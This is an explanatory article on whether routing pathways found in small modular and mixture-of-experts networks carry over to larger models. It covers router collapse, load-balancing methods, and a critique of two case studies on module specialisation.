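# Do the pathways found in small modular neural networks survive in larger models and on harder tasks?

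## How modular networks route their inputs, and what it would mean for a finding to scale

A modular neural network consists of separate sub-networks, called modules, and only some of them process any given input. The network can learn to use one group of modules regularly for one kind of task and a different group for another. Such a group, running across the network's layers, is called a pathway. Some very small networks have clear pathways, including the Mixture-of-Pathways model, which learned 82 cognitive tasks. Whether pathways survive in larger models and on harder tasks matters in practice because the biggest language models now have modules too.

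The modular design in those language models is the mixture of experts, or MoE. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li (2026), dates its basic form to 1991. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse version, in which most modules stay idle for any one input. This version has since become the usual choice. When Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) wrote *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, all ten top-ranked models with published architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were MoEs.

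### Inside an MoE layer

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies and adds using its own stored numbers (called parameters or weights), and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error, called the loss. For each batch of examples, a program measures the loss, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect it (the gradient), and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a language model, the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the usual loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

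In an ordinary "dense" model, every layer applies all its weights to every token. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token on its own) with $E$ parallel blocks called experts, which usually have the same shape but separate weights. In top-k routing, a small learned component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the $k$ highest-scoring experts process it. Despite the name, an expert need not correspond to a subject such as chemistry or French. Researchers have to measure specialisation, the degree to which an expert receives, or is needed for, one kind of input. An expert can receive a kind of input without being needed for it.

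Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the token's vector and $\mathbf{r}_i$ for the router's weight vector for expert $i$. The layer first computes a score for each expert:

$$z_i = \mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

It then takes the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into gate weights, the share that each selected expert's output has in the result:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{z_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in T$$

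This exponentiate-and-divide operation is the softmax. The output is the weighted sum

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \in T} w_i \, \mathrm{Expert}_i(\mathbf{x})$$

*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) uses exactly this form, with 16 experts and $k = 2$.

A smaller case has four experts, $k = 2$, and a token with $\mathbf{x} = (1, 2)$. The router's four weight vectors are $(1, 0.5)$, $(0, 0.5)$, $(0.5, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$. The scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, so only experts 1 and 2 process the token. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the gate weights are $7.39/10.11 \approx 0.73$ and $2.72/10.11 \approx 0.27$. If expert 1 returns $(4, 0)$ and expert 2 returns $(0, 2)$, the layer's output is roughly $(2.92, 0.54)$.

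Published models differ in how they compute the gate weights. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) and *RouterInterp* (2026) apply the softmax to all $E$ experts first and select afterwards. The gate weights in the example would then be 0.61 and 0.22, which no longer sum to one. This order makes $k = 1$ workable. With a single selected expert, the select-first formula gives a gate weight of exactly 1 whatever the score, so the router gets no gradient to learn from. With the softmax over all experts, the weight still depends on the score, and Fedus and his co-authors trained models with up to a trillion parameters that way. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) uses a third variant, taken from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The layer applies a sigmoid function to each score separately and divides by the sum over the selected experts, and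 an extra shared expert processes every token.

A large model has many MoE layers, each with its own router. A token's expert path is the sequence of experts it passes through across these layers. With four experts per layer and $k = 2$, each layer has six possible pairs, so ten layers allow $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, paths. If a network regularly used a few of these paths, that would be a meaningful finding about what it learned.

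### Why routers collapse, and what stops them

With the select-first formula, the main loss trains the router only through the gate weights of the selected experts. If an expert is outside the top $k$ for a token, it contributes nothing to the output, so neither it nor its router vector gets any gradient from that token, as Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) explain in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*.

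This makes the start of training risky, because random initial weights favour some experts before any learning has happened. Others may get no tokens at all, a problem that *Robust Experts* (2025) describes in image-recognition networks. The favoured experts train, improve, and so attract higher scores. Shazeer and colleagues described this self-reinforcing imbalance, known as router collapse, after observing that their router tended to give large weights to the same few experts every time.

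*Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) reduces the loop to a small idealised model. Let $p_i$ be the share of routing that goes to expert $i$, and $\ell_i$ that expert's loss. All shares start equal, apart from a tiny perturbation, and then shift towards the experts with lower loss:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = \ell_j - \ell_i$$

If an expert that receives more inputs also improves faster, a small early lead widens the gap in loss between experts, and that expert then receives an even larger share of the inputs until, with two experts, it receives all of them.

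When an expert's softmax probability is close to zero, changing its score barely changes that probability, so a neglected expert recovers very slowly even when the gradient favours it. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) found in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that, for two experts with a steady advantage to the neglected one, the time it needs to regain a fixed threshold grows like $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is its starting probability. Recovering from a probability of 0.001 thus takes roughly ten times as long as recovering from 0.01. The paper also proves that in a simplified model with trainable experts, every expert keeps some probability in the limit, so collapse in that model is long-lasting but not permanent. However, a training run can end before the expert recovers, and top-k selection cuts a low-scoring expert off altogether.

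It is unclear how much collapse harms prediction. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) reports collapse in the early and late layers of small models trained without balancing, yet their validation perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was nearly the same as with balancing, at 10.674 against 10.667. In *OLMoE* (2024), however, balancing improved both training and validation loss after only a few billion tokens. Balancing also helps large models run faster, because their experts are spread over many chips and one overloaded chip delays the rest.

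The standard remedy adds a second loss to the main one:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

Both quantities are averages over a set of tokens called the balancing scope. $f_i$ is the fraction of routing assignments that go to expert $i$. $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$, from a softmax over all $E$ experts. For four experts in perfect balance, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals 1/4 and the loss is 1. With $k = 1$, loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and average probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give a loss of 1.36, and total collapse onto one expert gives 4. The factor $E$ keeps the balanced value at 1 for any number of experts.

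Since $f_i$ is a count, it has no gradient, and training can reduce this loss only through $P_i$. The gradient with respect to each $P_i$ is proportional to $f_i$, so the loss pushes the busiest experts' probabilities down most strongly. Fedus and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 down to 0.00001 for the balancing loss and chose 0.01, which was large enough to balance the load without overwhelming the main loss.

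Because $P_i$ depends on every expert's score, the balancing loss has the side effect of sending a gradient from every token to every router vector, including those of experts that never processed the token. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with expert-bias balancing, which adds a bias to each expert's score. The bias affects which experts the top-k rule selects but is not used to compute the gate weights. It starts at zero, and after each training batch the algorithm lowers it by a fixed step for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones.

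Ahrac and colleagues compared the two remedies in a pair of one-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, starting weights and number of training tokens. With the balancing loss, the average cosine similarity between router vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.57 and 0.63 in the three layers they examined. With expert biases, it was between 0.13 and 0.32. When router vectors are more similar, experts' scores differ less, which makes the experts less likely to specialise.

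But neither remedy forces the router to spread each token evenly across experts. Xu and colleagues point out that individual inputs can concentrate on different experts while the total loads stay balanced. Suppose all German text went to experts 1 and 2 and all Korean text to experts 3 and 4, in equal amounts. The loads would be even if balance were measured over both languages together, but the network would still have two separate routes. We can therefore learn little from even loads about whether a network has pathways.

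### What can grow

An MoE model's total parameters are all the weights it holds, and its active parameters are the smaller number it uses for any one token. For a model without shared experts, Li approximates the active parameters as the weights outside the experts plus a fraction $k/E$ of the weights inside them. Mixtral 8×7B, an open model from 2024 with $E = 8$ experts per layer and $k = 2$, has 46.7 billion total and 12.9 billion active parameters. By this approximation, about 45.1 billion of its parameters are in the experts and 1.6 billion are elsewhere.

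Which of two models is larger can depend on whether one counts total or active parameters. Kimi K2 has more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 (1.04 trillion against 671 billion) but fewer active ones (32.6 billion against 37 billion).

A network can also scale in its number of experts, but adding experts of a fixed size also adds total parameters. Shazeer and colleagues increased both at once when they went from 4 experts to 4,096 with roughly constant computation per token. Splitting each expert into several smaller ones and raising $k$ by the same factor increases the number of experts without changing total or active parameters. Depth, the number of layers, matters particularly for pathways because a pathway usually spans several layers. Training data can grow in quantity or in variety. Task difficulty has no agreed unit, and a model a thousand times bigger may still be tested on an easy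 task.

Studies usually change several of these together. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, tested routing methods in a small model and then in a larger one, and they give the specifications of both:

| | Small model | Larger model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 270 million | 9.6 billion | about 35× |
| Active parameters | 50 million | 0.8 billion | 16× |
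| Experts per MoE layer | 32 | 128 | 4× |
| Layers | 1 | 18, of which 9 are MoE layers | 18× |
| Training tokens | 10.5 billion | 2 trillion | about 190× |
| Training text | Wikipedia in eight languages | Dolma3, a general training mix | different kind |

This is fine for their purpose, but when a result fails to carry over between two models like these, nobody can tell which row explains the failure. Released models are even harder to compare because, as Li notes, their training data, token counts and optimisers (the procedures that update the weights) often differ as well.

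### Three things "it scales" can mean

Someone who reports that a finding from a small network scales may be making any of three claims:

1. The same structure appears in the larger model.
2. The same cause produces it there.
3. A comparison between methods, made at small scale, comes out the same way at large scale.

A claim that two networks share a structure should specify how they match, because they can match in some respects and differ in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five such respects: what a component does, where it sits, when in training it forms, how it relates to other components, and what region of weight space it occupies. He tested position and timing on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. He looked for heads that draw mainly on the immediately preceding token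 in four sizes of the open model family Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starts for each. At every size the heads emerged after roughly a thousand training steps, somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their timing was more consistent than their position, since the layer in which they emerged varied a good deal across random starts and especially across sizes. For most findings, it is still an open question whether the same structure appears in different networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits, as not yet settled by comparisons across model families.

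Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions. Causal claims require interventions, which take a lot of compute in large models. Ahrac and colleagues, for example, found that higher router scores go with stronger responses inside the selected expert in three released models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This is decent evidence that the structure recurs across models. Their evidence that the balancing loss makes router vectors alike comes from the pair of one-billion-parameter models, where they could change the balancing rule while keeping the architecture and training setup fixed. The effect may well hold in a model a hundred times larger, but showing that would take another pair of training runs.

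Comparisons between methods matter most to people who build models, since they want to choose a method using small models and then use it at full size. Falke and colleagues warn that many routing methods perform alike in small models but behave differently in large ones. One comparison that did carry over comes from Wang and colleagues, who tuned expert-bias balancing in a one-billion-parameter model and kept the settings for a three-billion-parameter one. It beat the balancing loss in both, with perplexities of 9.50 against 9.56 in the smaller model and 7.92 against 7.97 in the larger. They attributed the advantage to the absence of interfering gradients, but Falke and colleagues found the two methods about equal once both balanced over the same scope, so that explanation is at best incomplete.

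## Case 1: pathways in a small network trained on 82 cognitive tasks

Brain regions form different groups for different tasks, and neuroscientists want to know how these groups arise. Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, studied this in artificial networks small enough to train in an hour. With ordinary training, the experts in different layers did not form pathways. Pathways did form, by the researchers' criteria, after they made three changes to training. They added a penalty for using larger experts, adjusted that penalty according to the network's performance on each task, and randomly switched off experts that the router hardly used. They call a network with all three changes a Mixture-of-Pathways model.

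### The network and its tasks

The network has three layers, each with two recurrent experts (one with 16 neurons and one with 32) and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The recurrent experts are gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one timestep at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. Experts in language models usually have no such memory and are all the same size, although some language models have skip connections or experts of different sizes.

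The router in each layer is also a GRU, with 64 neurons. At every timestep it gives the layer's three experts gate weights that sum to one. There is no top-k selection, so all three experts run at every step and contribute to the output. The routers are the largest parts of the network. By the standard formula for a GRU, the first layer's router has about 22,000 weights, compared with 8,000 for the larger expert and 3,200 for the smaller one. That puts the whole network at around 100,000 weights. Mixtral 8×7B has several hundred thousand times as many.

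The 82 tasks come from Mod-Cog, a collection that Mikail Khona and colleagues developed from 20 simpler tasks. In the Go task, the network receives a value in one of two input channels and has to report it once a "fixation" signal switches off. In a decision task, both channels carry noisy stimuli, and the network has to report the value with the highest average intensity in the first channel. Some versions add a delay, so the network has to remember the stimulus. Others require an answer that drifts steadily in one direction during the response.

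A trial lasts 0.8 to 3 seconds of simulated time, in steps of 100 milliseconds. At each step the network receives the fixation signal (one number), the two stimuli (16 numbers each) and a label for the current task. The label is a list of 82 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1, and a learned layer compresses it to 16 numbers. The network should output zero during fixation and then choose among 16 possible values.

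One training run takes 10,000 steps, or about an hour on a single NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre chip. Cook and colleagues did 180 runs, training the same network many times from different random starting weights to check whether the same pathways came back. This is the main advantage of working with such a small network, since nobody trains a frontier language model 20 times for such a check.

### Agreement between training runs

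Cook and colleagues set three criteria for saying that pathways have formed:

1. Pathways should be consistent, meaning that two networks that learn the same tasks should develop similar ones.
2. They should be self-sufficient, so that removing the experts outside a pathway leaves performance largely intact.
3. They should be distinct, meaning that a network has several of them and reuses each for a group of similar tasks.

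To test consistency, the researchers calculated a score for each task, the learned pathway complexity, which measures how heavily the network relies on its larger experts:

$$\mathrm{LPC}_i = \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \sum_{j} w_{i,j,t}\, s_j^2$$

Here $w_{i,j,t}$ is the gate weight of expert $j$ at timestep $t$ of task $i$, and $T_i$ is the number of timesteps in task $i$. The size $s_j$ is the number of neurons in expert $j$, or zero for a skip connection. The formula squares $s_j$ because the memory for an expert's weights grows roughly with the square of its number of neurons.

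Suppose one layer gives a weight of 0.5 to the skip connection, 0.3 to the small expert and 0.2 to the large one. Its complexity at that timestep is $0.3 \times 256 + 0.2 \times 1024 = 281.6$. The score for the task adds up the complexities of all three layers and averages the total over the timesteps, so it can range from 0, if the network uses only skip connections, to 3,072.

Each network has a list of 82 scores. Cook and colleagues trained 20 networks with each version of the loss, which makes 190 pairs per version, and calculated the correlation between the two lists in every pair. In the baseline, with no changes to training, the average correlation was 0.03, so the amount of computation one network used on a task barely predicted the amount another would use.

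They then added the complexity score to the loss, multiplied by a small constant $\alpha$, so that using large experts had a price. This routing cost raised the correlation to 0.15. The much bigger improvement came from dividing the cost by the network's current loss on the task:

$$L = L_{\text{fix}} + \sum_i \left( L_{\text{response},i} + \frac{\alpha \, \mathrm{LPC}_i}{L_{\text{response},i} + \epsilon} \right)$$

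$L_{\text{fix}}$ measures errors during fixation, $L_{\text{response},i}$ measures errors in the responses to task $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Cook and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.00001, so the numerator is 0.008 for a task with a complexity score of 800. If the network is still bad at the task, with a response loss of 0.5, the routing penalty is only 0.016. Once the response loss is down to 0.01, the penalty is 0.8, which is 80 times the response loss itself. The penalty for using large experts therefore grows as the network learns the task.

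| Training | Average correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.03 |
| With routing cost | 0.15 |
| With routing cost scaled by performance | 0.71 |
| With scaled cost and expert dropout | 0.51 |

Expert dropout, in the last row, randomly switches off little-used experts. It made the networks agree less with one another, but Cook and colleagues kept it because the networks could not meet the second criterion without it.

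The scaling may not explain all of the increase from 0.15 to 0.71. In the paper's appendix, the formula for the plain routing cost sums over timesteps, while the scaled version averages over them, so the two versions may also differ in overall strength.

A correlation of 0.71 is high, but it compares only one number per task, and quite different routes can produce the same number. A layer with weights of 0.725 for the skip connection, 0 for the small expert and 0.275 for the large one also has a complexity of 281.6, without using the small expert at all. A network that does most of its computation in the first layer can get the same score as one that does it in the third. Two networks' scores could therefore correlate perfectly even if the networks sent every task through different experts.

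This would be easy to check by comparing the nine gate weights directly. Each layer of Cook and colleagues' network has exactly one small expert, one large expert and one skip connection, so it is clear which weights to compare between runs. The comparison is awkward in an ordinary MoE language model, because the experts in a layer start out interchangeable and expert 5 in one run has no obvious counterpart in another.

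The other difficulty is that the loss directly affects the complexity score used in the test. All 20 networks learn the same 82 tasks, and the easy tasks presumably reach a low response loss early in every run. The scaled penalty then reduces the complexity of those tasks most strongly. This alone would give the networks similar rankings of tasks by complexity. So the result supports the modest conclusion that networks trained with this loss give each task a similar amount of computation. They may also use similar pathways for each task, but the correlation cannot establish that.

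### Blocking the experts with low weights

For the second criterion, Cook and colleagues blocked every expert whose gate weight was below a threshold and measured how much accuracy fell. In networks without expert dropout, a threshold of 0.025 reduced average accuracy from 98.2% to 16.4%, even though it blocked only experts to which the router gave almost no weight.

Experts with 2.5% of the weight may matter so much because their outputs are large. Cook and colleagues describe them as contributing 2.5% or less to the layer's output, but that is only right if all experts produce outputs of similar size. The GRUs in this network use an activation function with no upper limit (ReLU), so their outputs can differ a lot. An expert with a gate weight of 0.02 and an output of 100 adds 2 to the layer's result, while one with a weight of 0.98 and an output of 1 adds 0.98. So a low gate weight is weak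 evidence that an expert is outside the pathway.

Low-weight experts also mattered in an unrelated network. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) describes a three-layer model with a shared set of experts, trained jointly on three physics tasks. When the researchers forced each task through only its highest-weighted experts, the model was less accurate than with the ordinary weighted mixture, by a factor of 14 on one task and 3.6 on another. On the third task it made almost no difference.

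Cook and colleagues' remedy was to switch off low-weight experts at random during training. At each timestep, an expert with gate weight $w_j$ drops out with probability

$$p_j = \beta - \frac{\beta}{\gamma} w_j \quad \text{if } w_j < \gamma, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.1, so an expert with at least 10% of the weight never drops out. $\beta$ is the probability that an expert with no weight drops out. With $\beta = 0.8$, an expert with a weight of 0.025 drops out with probability $0.8 - 8 \times 0.025 = 0.6$, and one with a weight of 0.05 drops out with probability 0.4.

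The researchers trained ten networks at each of 11 values of $\beta$, from 0 to 1, and settled on 0.8. Blocking the low-weight experts in those networks reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 74.4%. The caption of the corresponding figure gives slightly different numbers, with accuracy falling from 86.5% to 77.7% with dropout and from 98.2% to 15.1% without it. Papernotes' *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, a summary of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, repeats the figures from the text. On either set of numbers, blocking lowers accuracy by around ten percentage points in the networks with dropout and by more than 80 in those without it.

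This gain in robustness is real but unsurprising, since dropout exposes the network throughout training to nearly the same disruption that the test applies. The test also falls a little short of the criterion, because it blocks whichever experts have low weights at a given moment rather than everything outside a pathway. A closer test would identify the experts a task regularly uses and disable all the others for the whole task, which is more like what researchers do when they cut experts out of large language models.

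*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tests several dropout settings in a larger model, an MoE with 200 million parameters. Higher dropout made the router's choices more stable late in training but reduced expert specialisation, measured by the effect of knocking out an expert. The comparison with Cook and colleagues is loose because they only drop experts with low weights. Still, it shows that a network can be robust to losing an expert for two different reasons. It may have self-contained pathways that do not need the missing expert, or it may have spread the same abilities over many experts, in which case it is less specialised and arguably has less of a pathway.

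The robustness also comes with lower accuracy. Cook and colleagues call the effect of dropout on performance relatively minor, but it lowered accuracy from 98.2% to about 86% before any blocking. Papernotes reports a smaller loss from a separate comparison, with 91.1% for the baseline, 90.1% for a network with the scaled routing cost but no dropout, and 83.0% for the full model. The two sets of figures do not match, and it is unclear why the networks without dropout score so much higher in the first. Both suggest that dropout causes most of the loss in accuracy.

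### How different the pathways are

For the third criterion, Cook and colleagues averaged each task's gate weights separately before the stimulus, during it, and during the response. With nine experts, this gives 27 numbers per task. They then sorted the 82 tasks into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items into a preset number of clusters.

Before the stimulus appeared, there was nothing to process, and the full model used mainly the skip connections for most tasks. For many of them it kept to this route, which takes the least computation, during the stimulus too, because the correct output was still zero. The routes for different tasks diverged during the response. In one Go trial, the network switched from the skip connections to the small experts in layers 1 and 2 but kept using the skip connection in layer 3. In a trial of a harder task, it changed routes several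 times.

The baseline also spread its tasks more evenly across clusters than the full model, which had several clusters of more than 20 tasks and many small ones. The largest cluster was significantly larger in the full model ($p = 0.014$), but this is weak evidence that the clusters are distinct. K-means returns ten clusters whether or not the data contain ten groups, and a very large cluster may simply mean that most tasks take the same low-compute route. The average routing pattern of each cluster is better evidence. The clusters used visibly different combinations of experts in the full model and much the same combinations in the baseline. But the criterion also requires that tasks sharing a pathway be similar to one another, which neither cluster sizes nor routing patterns can show.

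The differences were also smaller than the word "pathway" may suggest. The routers mix the same nine experts in different proportions rather than sending tasks to separate experts. Even in the cluster that relied most on the large experts, their average gate weight was only 0.11, though in the complexity score that counts for as much as a weight of 0.44 on a small expert.

### Harder tasks and larger experts

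Cook and colleagues tested whether the network uses its larger experts mainly for harder tasks. To measure difficulty independently of the network, they trained separate 64-neuron GRUs on each task alone. They defined a task's difficulty as the median number of training steps, over five attempts, that a GRU needed to reach 99% accuracy.

This measure of difficulty is sensible, but even the hardest of the 82 tasks are fairly easy, since a single GRU the size of one router can master every one of them. A "hard" task here is one that a very small network learns slowly, which may have little to do with what makes a mathematical proof or a long programming job hard for a language model.

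By this measure, harder tasks had more complex pathways. Papernotes reports a correlation between difficulty and complexity of 0.54 in the full model and −0.01 in the baseline. *Brain-Like Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, a short conference paper by Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), had already reported the same pattern in networks without expert dropout, with correlations of 0.62 against 0.12, averaged over five training runs.

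The researchers then disabled the large expert in every layer. The full model still did the easy tasks with high accuracy but got much worse at the hard ones. The baseline dropped to near chance on all tasks. Cook and colleagues compare this with damage to the brain's multiple-demand system, a set of frontal and parietal regions active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Patients with such damage struggle with hard problems but can usually manage simple ones.

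Disabling experts probably gives the paper's best evidence for pathways. The network can do easy tasks without the large experts but depends on them for hard tasks. Disabling an expert tests whether the network needs it, whereas the other measurements mostly describe where the router puts its weight.

This result is less surprising given that the loss favours it. An easy task soon has a low response loss, which raises its routing cost and pushes it towards small experts. A hard task keeps a higher response loss, so its routing cost stays low and it can go on using large experts. The network could have found another solution, but one would expect a link between difficulty and complexity from the formula.

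Animals often need the cortex to learn a complex skill, but simpler regions below the cortex can take over once they have learned it. Cook and colleagues looked for a similar shift by tracking each task's complexity score through training. Complexity first rose and then gradually fell for hard tasks, while it fell from the start for the simplest ones. Across the 82 tasks, the correlation between difficulty and the change in complexity over the first 1,000 training steps was 0.31, compared with −0.48 in the baseline.

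The fall occurs because the routing cost grows as the network masters a task. The formula doesn't explain the early rise in the same way, because a low routing cost allows the network to use large experts but doesn't encourage it. The rise therefore suggests that large experts help the network learn hard tasks. However, a correlation of 0.31 means that difficulty accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between tasks.

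The negative correlation in the baseline is harder to interpret. Cook and colleagues attribute it to the routing loss, which they say moves tasks the baseline cannot yet solve to simpler pathways too early. But they define the baseline as having no routing loss. Either the network in that comparison was a different variant, or something else caused the pattern.

Several variants of the model show how much these results depend on the training setup. Papernotes lists the following results:

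| Variant | Accuracy | Correlation of difficulty with complexity | Correlation of difficulty with early change in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.1% | −0.01 | −0.49 |
| Full model | 83.0% | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Without expert dropout | 90.1% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Routing cost ten times higher | 69.0% | −0.57 | −0.37 |
| Routing cost ten times lower | 89.7% | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Without the task embedding | 83.0% | 0.58 | 0.58 |

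The link between task difficulty and complexity is fairly robust. It holds without dropout and with a much lower routing cost, and in both cases the network keeps almost all of the baseline's accuracy. Dropout is therefore unnecessary if the only goal is for harder tasks to get larger experts.

The early rise in complexity is more fragile, and the correlation almost disappears without dropout. This is odd because Cook and colleagues didn't use dropout in their conference paper either, yet they reported that complexity rose and then fell for hard tasks. They gave no correlation for the rise there, so it may have been weak or limited to some of the tasks.

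A routing cost that is ten times too high reverses both relationships, probably because the penalty for using large experts then outweighs their benefit on hard tasks. The network sends those tasks down routes with a lower routing cost and fails at them. Cook and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, the network uses only skip connections and solves nothing. They add that there may be better ways of choosing $\alpha$ than the one they used. That matters for larger models, where trying several values would require several expensive training runs.

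### What the task label does

Every input to the network includes a label that identifies the task. The routers could therefore learn something close to a look-up table, with one setting for each of the 82 labels. They learn more than that, since the routes also change within a trial as the fixation signal and the stimuli change. But a language model normally has to infer the task from the text, which this network never has to do.

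The variant without the task embedding, in the last row of the table, probably does not test this problem. The embedding is the layer that compresses the task label, and this variant most likely received the label's 82 numbers directly. Some pairs of tasks present the same kind of stimuli and differ only in which channel the network has to report. Without any label, the network could not tell them apart, and its accuracy would hardly have stayed at 83.0%.

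The physics model in *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* shows more clearly how a task label can affect routes. With the label, its three tasks took different routes in the first layer and mostly shared a route in the deeper layers. Without the label, all three converged on a single route. This is only one model with three tasks, but it casts doubt on whether Cook and colleagues' pathways would form as clearly if the network had to identify the task without a label.

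Other researchers have also found that ordinary training leaves routing diffuse. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares three ways of training transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Training with the usual prediction loss produced no clear match between tasks and experts, and neither did adding a load-balancing loss. When the researchers added a loss that directly rewards routing by task, each task went mostly to one expert. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, so a network can do several tasks well without separating them. This may be why separation does not arise unless training rewards it.

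AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, went further and decided the modules' roles in advance. They divided the layers of a pretrained language model into four expert modules, modelled on brain networks for functions such as language, logic and social reasoning, and used a training curriculum to give each module its role. Removing a module caused large drops on the benchmarks that needed its specialty. The study shows that a real language model can have brain-inspired modules with measurable functions, but leaves open whether such modules would form on their own or whether a routing cost would produce them.

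### What a larger version would have to change

Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their method scales. They describe their model as small and their tasks as relatively simple, and say that testing whether it scales would require training larger models on more difficult tasks. They also note that their layers only pass signals forward, while the brain has many loops, and that a single measure of pathway formation would be better than three separate tests. In the preprint's abstract, they suggested that their changes to training might make MoE models in general more adaptive. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, omits this suggestion and describes only the effects of the changes on such models.

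The paper proposes using the routing cost in large models as a form of task-dependent load balancing. "Load balancing" is a loose description, because the routing cost does not spread the load evenly. It rewards the network for sending as much as possible through the skip connections, so a large model would still need a separate balancing method.

The routing cost also saves no computation in the small network, because every expert runs at every timestep, whatever its weight. A larger model would save computation only if it skipped the low-weight experts, as in top-k routing. The blocking test suggests that, if this network skipped them, it would still get roughly three quarters of its answers right with dropout but would be nearly useless without it.

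The performance scaling would be harder to carry over. The formula divides the routing penalty for each task by the loss on that task, so every training example needs a task label, which ordinary text lacks. A developer could divide by the loss on each token instead, but a token can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to the computation it needs. For example, the surname of a character who has just entered a story is hard to predict, and a larger expert would not make it much easier. Dividing by the loss would still reduce the penalty for using a large expert on that surname, just as it would for a difficult step in a calculation.

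## Case 2: controlled experiments on when small modules specialise

Cook and colleagues could test only whether their network's routes were consistent, self-sufficient and distinct, because nobody knows which experts it should use for a given cognitive task. With a simpler artificial task, researchers can work out the ideal division of labour before training. If they generate the data from four rules and give the network four modules, the ideal is one module per rule, and they can measure how far the trained network falls short of it. Three studies of small networks used tasks with a known ideal, and in all three, having separate modules was not enough to make a network divide the work between them.

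A network is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. It is functionally modular if the groups perform different functions. A network can be structurally modular without being functionally modular, because separate groups can perform the same function.

### How sparse the links have to be

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structural modularity produces functional modularity. Their network has two recurrent modules, with 25 neurons each in the main experiment. Each module sees an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to name one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the digits are both odd or both even. Ideally, each module would recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether it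 is odd or even.

There are 625 possible links between the modules in each direction. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction $p$ of these links that exist and measured structural modularity with $Q$, a standard score from network science. For two equal modules with dense internal connections, it is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

$Q$ is 0 when every link exists and approaches 0.5 as the links disappear. A value of 0.4, which already counts as very modular, corresponds to about 69 links in each direction.

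They measured functional modularity in three ways, all after training had finished:

- **Probing:** They trained a separate classifier to read each digit from the activity of one module.
- **Ablation:** They trained a classifier to read the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module and measured how much worse the classifier became.
- **Correlation:** They compared a module's activity on pairs of inputs that share one digit, to see which digit the activity follows.

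Each measure gives a number for every combination of module and digit, rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 55%. Chance accuracy is 10%, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.5, and the module's specialisation is the difference, 0.4. If the other module has the same values with the digits reversed, the whole network also scores 0.4.

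Specialisation was still weak by all three measures at values of $Q$ above 0.4 and rose steeply only near the maximum. This is probably because several dozen links can carry far more than the one bit the modules need to exchange, and nothing in the training discourages the network from using them.

Accuracy increased with the number of links, partly because more links mean more weights. So the networks with the most specialised modules were the least accurate. Specialisation here looks more like a side effect of poor communication between modules than a way to improve accuracy.

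### Scarce resources and separable tasks

Béna and Goodman then varied the task, the size of the modules and how the modules connect to inputs and outputs. The modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since recognising one digit then helps to predict the other. They specialised more when the inputs were letters from two separate sets, which made learning to read one set less useful for reading the other.

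Limited resources also encouraged specialisation, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs each module received. The main factor was the number of links between modules when each received only its own digit, and the number of neurons per module when both received both digits. Modules specialised once neither had enough neurons to recognise both digits alone.

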